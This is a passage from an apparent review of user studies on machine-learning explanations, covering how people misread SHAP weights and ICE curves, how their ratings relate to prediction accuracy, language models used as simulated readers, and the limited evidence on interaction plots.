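These results come from one fixed explanation for the whole model, so they do not show how people cope when a feature's weight changes between instances. They also apply only to people who understand the format, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 participants who failed a comprehension check.

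### Why text is harder than tables

The type of data also matters. A table has the same few features for every person, so what someone learns about age or education from one explanation can help with the next case. Many words in one film review never appear in the next, which may be why Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit on text, even from combining four methods. The picture task in the 2018 study was easier in this respect because participants saw many questions about the same picture, and an anchor such as "What" applied to a large share of them.

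The 2018 result for anchors is still largely unconfirmed. The 2020 and 2023 studies tested the same method under different conditions and found smaller benefits or none, and no one seems to have repeated the original design more recently.

### What people wrongly infer from weights and curves

Participants who misread an explanation often don't realise that it lacks the information they want. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Four treated a feature's SHAP weight as a guide to what would happen if the feature increased. All nine assumed that the trends in one applicant's ICE curves would hold for other applicants, an assumption that can fail when features interact. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes.

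Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with either SHAP weights or ICE curves. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among participants who saw only the explanation and a short description, those given weights recognised this 28.7% of the time and those given ICE curves 16.4% of the time.

Other participants could first question a chatbot about two example applicants. If the explanation couldn't answer a question, the chatbot said why and showed a different explanation that could. In the test, which they took without the chatbot, these participants recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions with weights and 60.6% with ICE curves. Participants whose chatbot only pointed out the limits recognised 49.7% and 34.3%. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose by about 13 points with the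 chatbot that also showed a different explanation, so participants hadn't just become more willing to say "cannot tell".

The chatbot's instructions included common mistakes from the interviews, and the test covered similar ones. The chatbot might help less with mistakes its designers had not anticipated.

### Ratings and correct predictions

The 2018 participants' preferences matched their precision. Of the 26, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them, and the other two were also more precise with anchors. But preference is not always a good guide. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is no evidence that ratings and accuracy were linked. The composite explanations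 were among the highest rated but did not clearly help participants predict the model.

A larger experiment partly supports this finding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people artificial time series, with highlights on the part that supposedly determined a classifier's decision. The highlights overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then predicted 20 more. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether their impression of it is reliable.

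Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so a good score on a prediction test doesn't prove that someone has understood the model.

People can understand an explanation better but rate it lower. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot only pointed out the limits of SHAP weights understood the weights better than participants without a chatbot, but rated the weights as less detailed.

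### Simulated readers

Testing people is slow, so some researchers have a language model read the explanations instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to compare two kinds of explanation: feature weights described in words, and the reasons language models write for their own answers. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth made such comparisons and found written reasoning much more useful than weights for predicting the models.

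The same paper warns that a language model standing in for a human reader can predict the classifier's output without using the explanation. For instance, it may judge a film review for itself and assume that the classifier agrees. A useful check is to give the language model the same inputs with no explanation, or with the explanation for a different input. If its accuracy hardly changes, the accuracy did not come from the explanation.

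Testing explanations with a program can also fail to show what people find difficult. Menon and colleagues had a program apply the explanations to the income data. Given eight times its usual number of examples, MaNtLE did about as well as LIME with its full number of queries. Yet people did much better with MaNtLE than with LIME, even without the extra examples. LIME's weights probably contained useful information that the crowd workers struggled to apply.

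Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated reader with limited memory and a penalty for time spent thinking. After they fitted it to each participant, its average accuracy in the forward test correlated with people's at 0.91 across 12 conditions. The correlation was 0.72 for the task of reversing a prediction. Because they fitted it to the same people, these figures don't show how well it would predict the results of a new study.

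### Forms with little or no human evidence

Methods designed to show interactions have been tested the least with people. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) contains the best available comparison of regional curves with heatmaps. Its model uses one-feature curves that differ between regions. For bike rentals, the effect of the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. The comparison model shows interactions as two-feature heatmaps, which readers have to combine with a main-effect curve.

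Twenty-five people answered questions about how the predicted rentals change with the hour. They got 54% right with the regional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. For a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, the figures were 40% and 12%. The gap remained among the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert, who scored 65% with curves and 31% with heatmaps.

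This result is encouraging for regional curves, but it rests on only two questions per format. All participants also used the curves first, after a practice session, and had no such session for heatmaps. The curves were exact parts of the model, whereas regional explanations of an existing model usually leave out some interactions.

The evidence is even weaker for plots with more features, because Kleinau and colleagues collected only ratings and comments in their small test of FINCH.

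Nobody seems to have tested recently whether interaction weights help people predict a model, but in principle they should. In the toy example "not bad", the weights are −1 for "bad", 0 for "not" and +2 for the pair. If either word is deleted, the remaining word's weight is the correct score. A reader who used Shapley values this way would predict 0 for "bad" alone and 1 for "not" alone, both wrong. But to use interaction weights, people have to add up the right entries, and with dozens of interactions listed, they may find that as hard as reading heatmaps.
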